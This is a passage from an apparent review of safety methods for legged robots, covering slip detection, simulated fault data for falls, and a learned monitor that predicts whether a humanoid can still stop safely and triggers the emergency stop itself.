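Predictors that use body readings can respond to slippery ground only after the robot has begun to react to it. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a quadruped switches to a recovery policy when its predicted chance of recovering drops below a threshold. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes software that detects floors more slippery than those in training by measuring how much several predictions disagree. The software also flags about 5% of ordinary time steps, or two to three a second at 50 steps per second,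 so a usable alarm would have to combine several readings.

The training data for such predictors also has to contain realistic combinations of faults and disturbances. *SafeFall* (2025) simulated 81,920 sequences in which a two-legged robot became unstable. Each sequence had one to three causes, such as a slipping foot and a control delay, in proportions based on how often they had occurred together on real hardware. Such hardware records are also a first step towards estimating the probabilities needed to calculate a failure rate.

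A warning helps only if the robot can still do something safe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could reach a stable standing posture if someone pressed the emergency stop at that moment. They took states from normal operation, simulated a stop from each, and recorded whether the robot fell or hit anything. Most stops succeeded, so they used importance sampling to collect more examples from states where the network predicted poorly.

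The network can trigger the stop automatically before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop safely. On a staircase or a slippery ramp, this could avoid the danger of someone pressing the button too late. However, Sun and colleagues train the network for one known task and environment. If the floor has become slippery since training, the network could classify a stop as safe when it no longer is.
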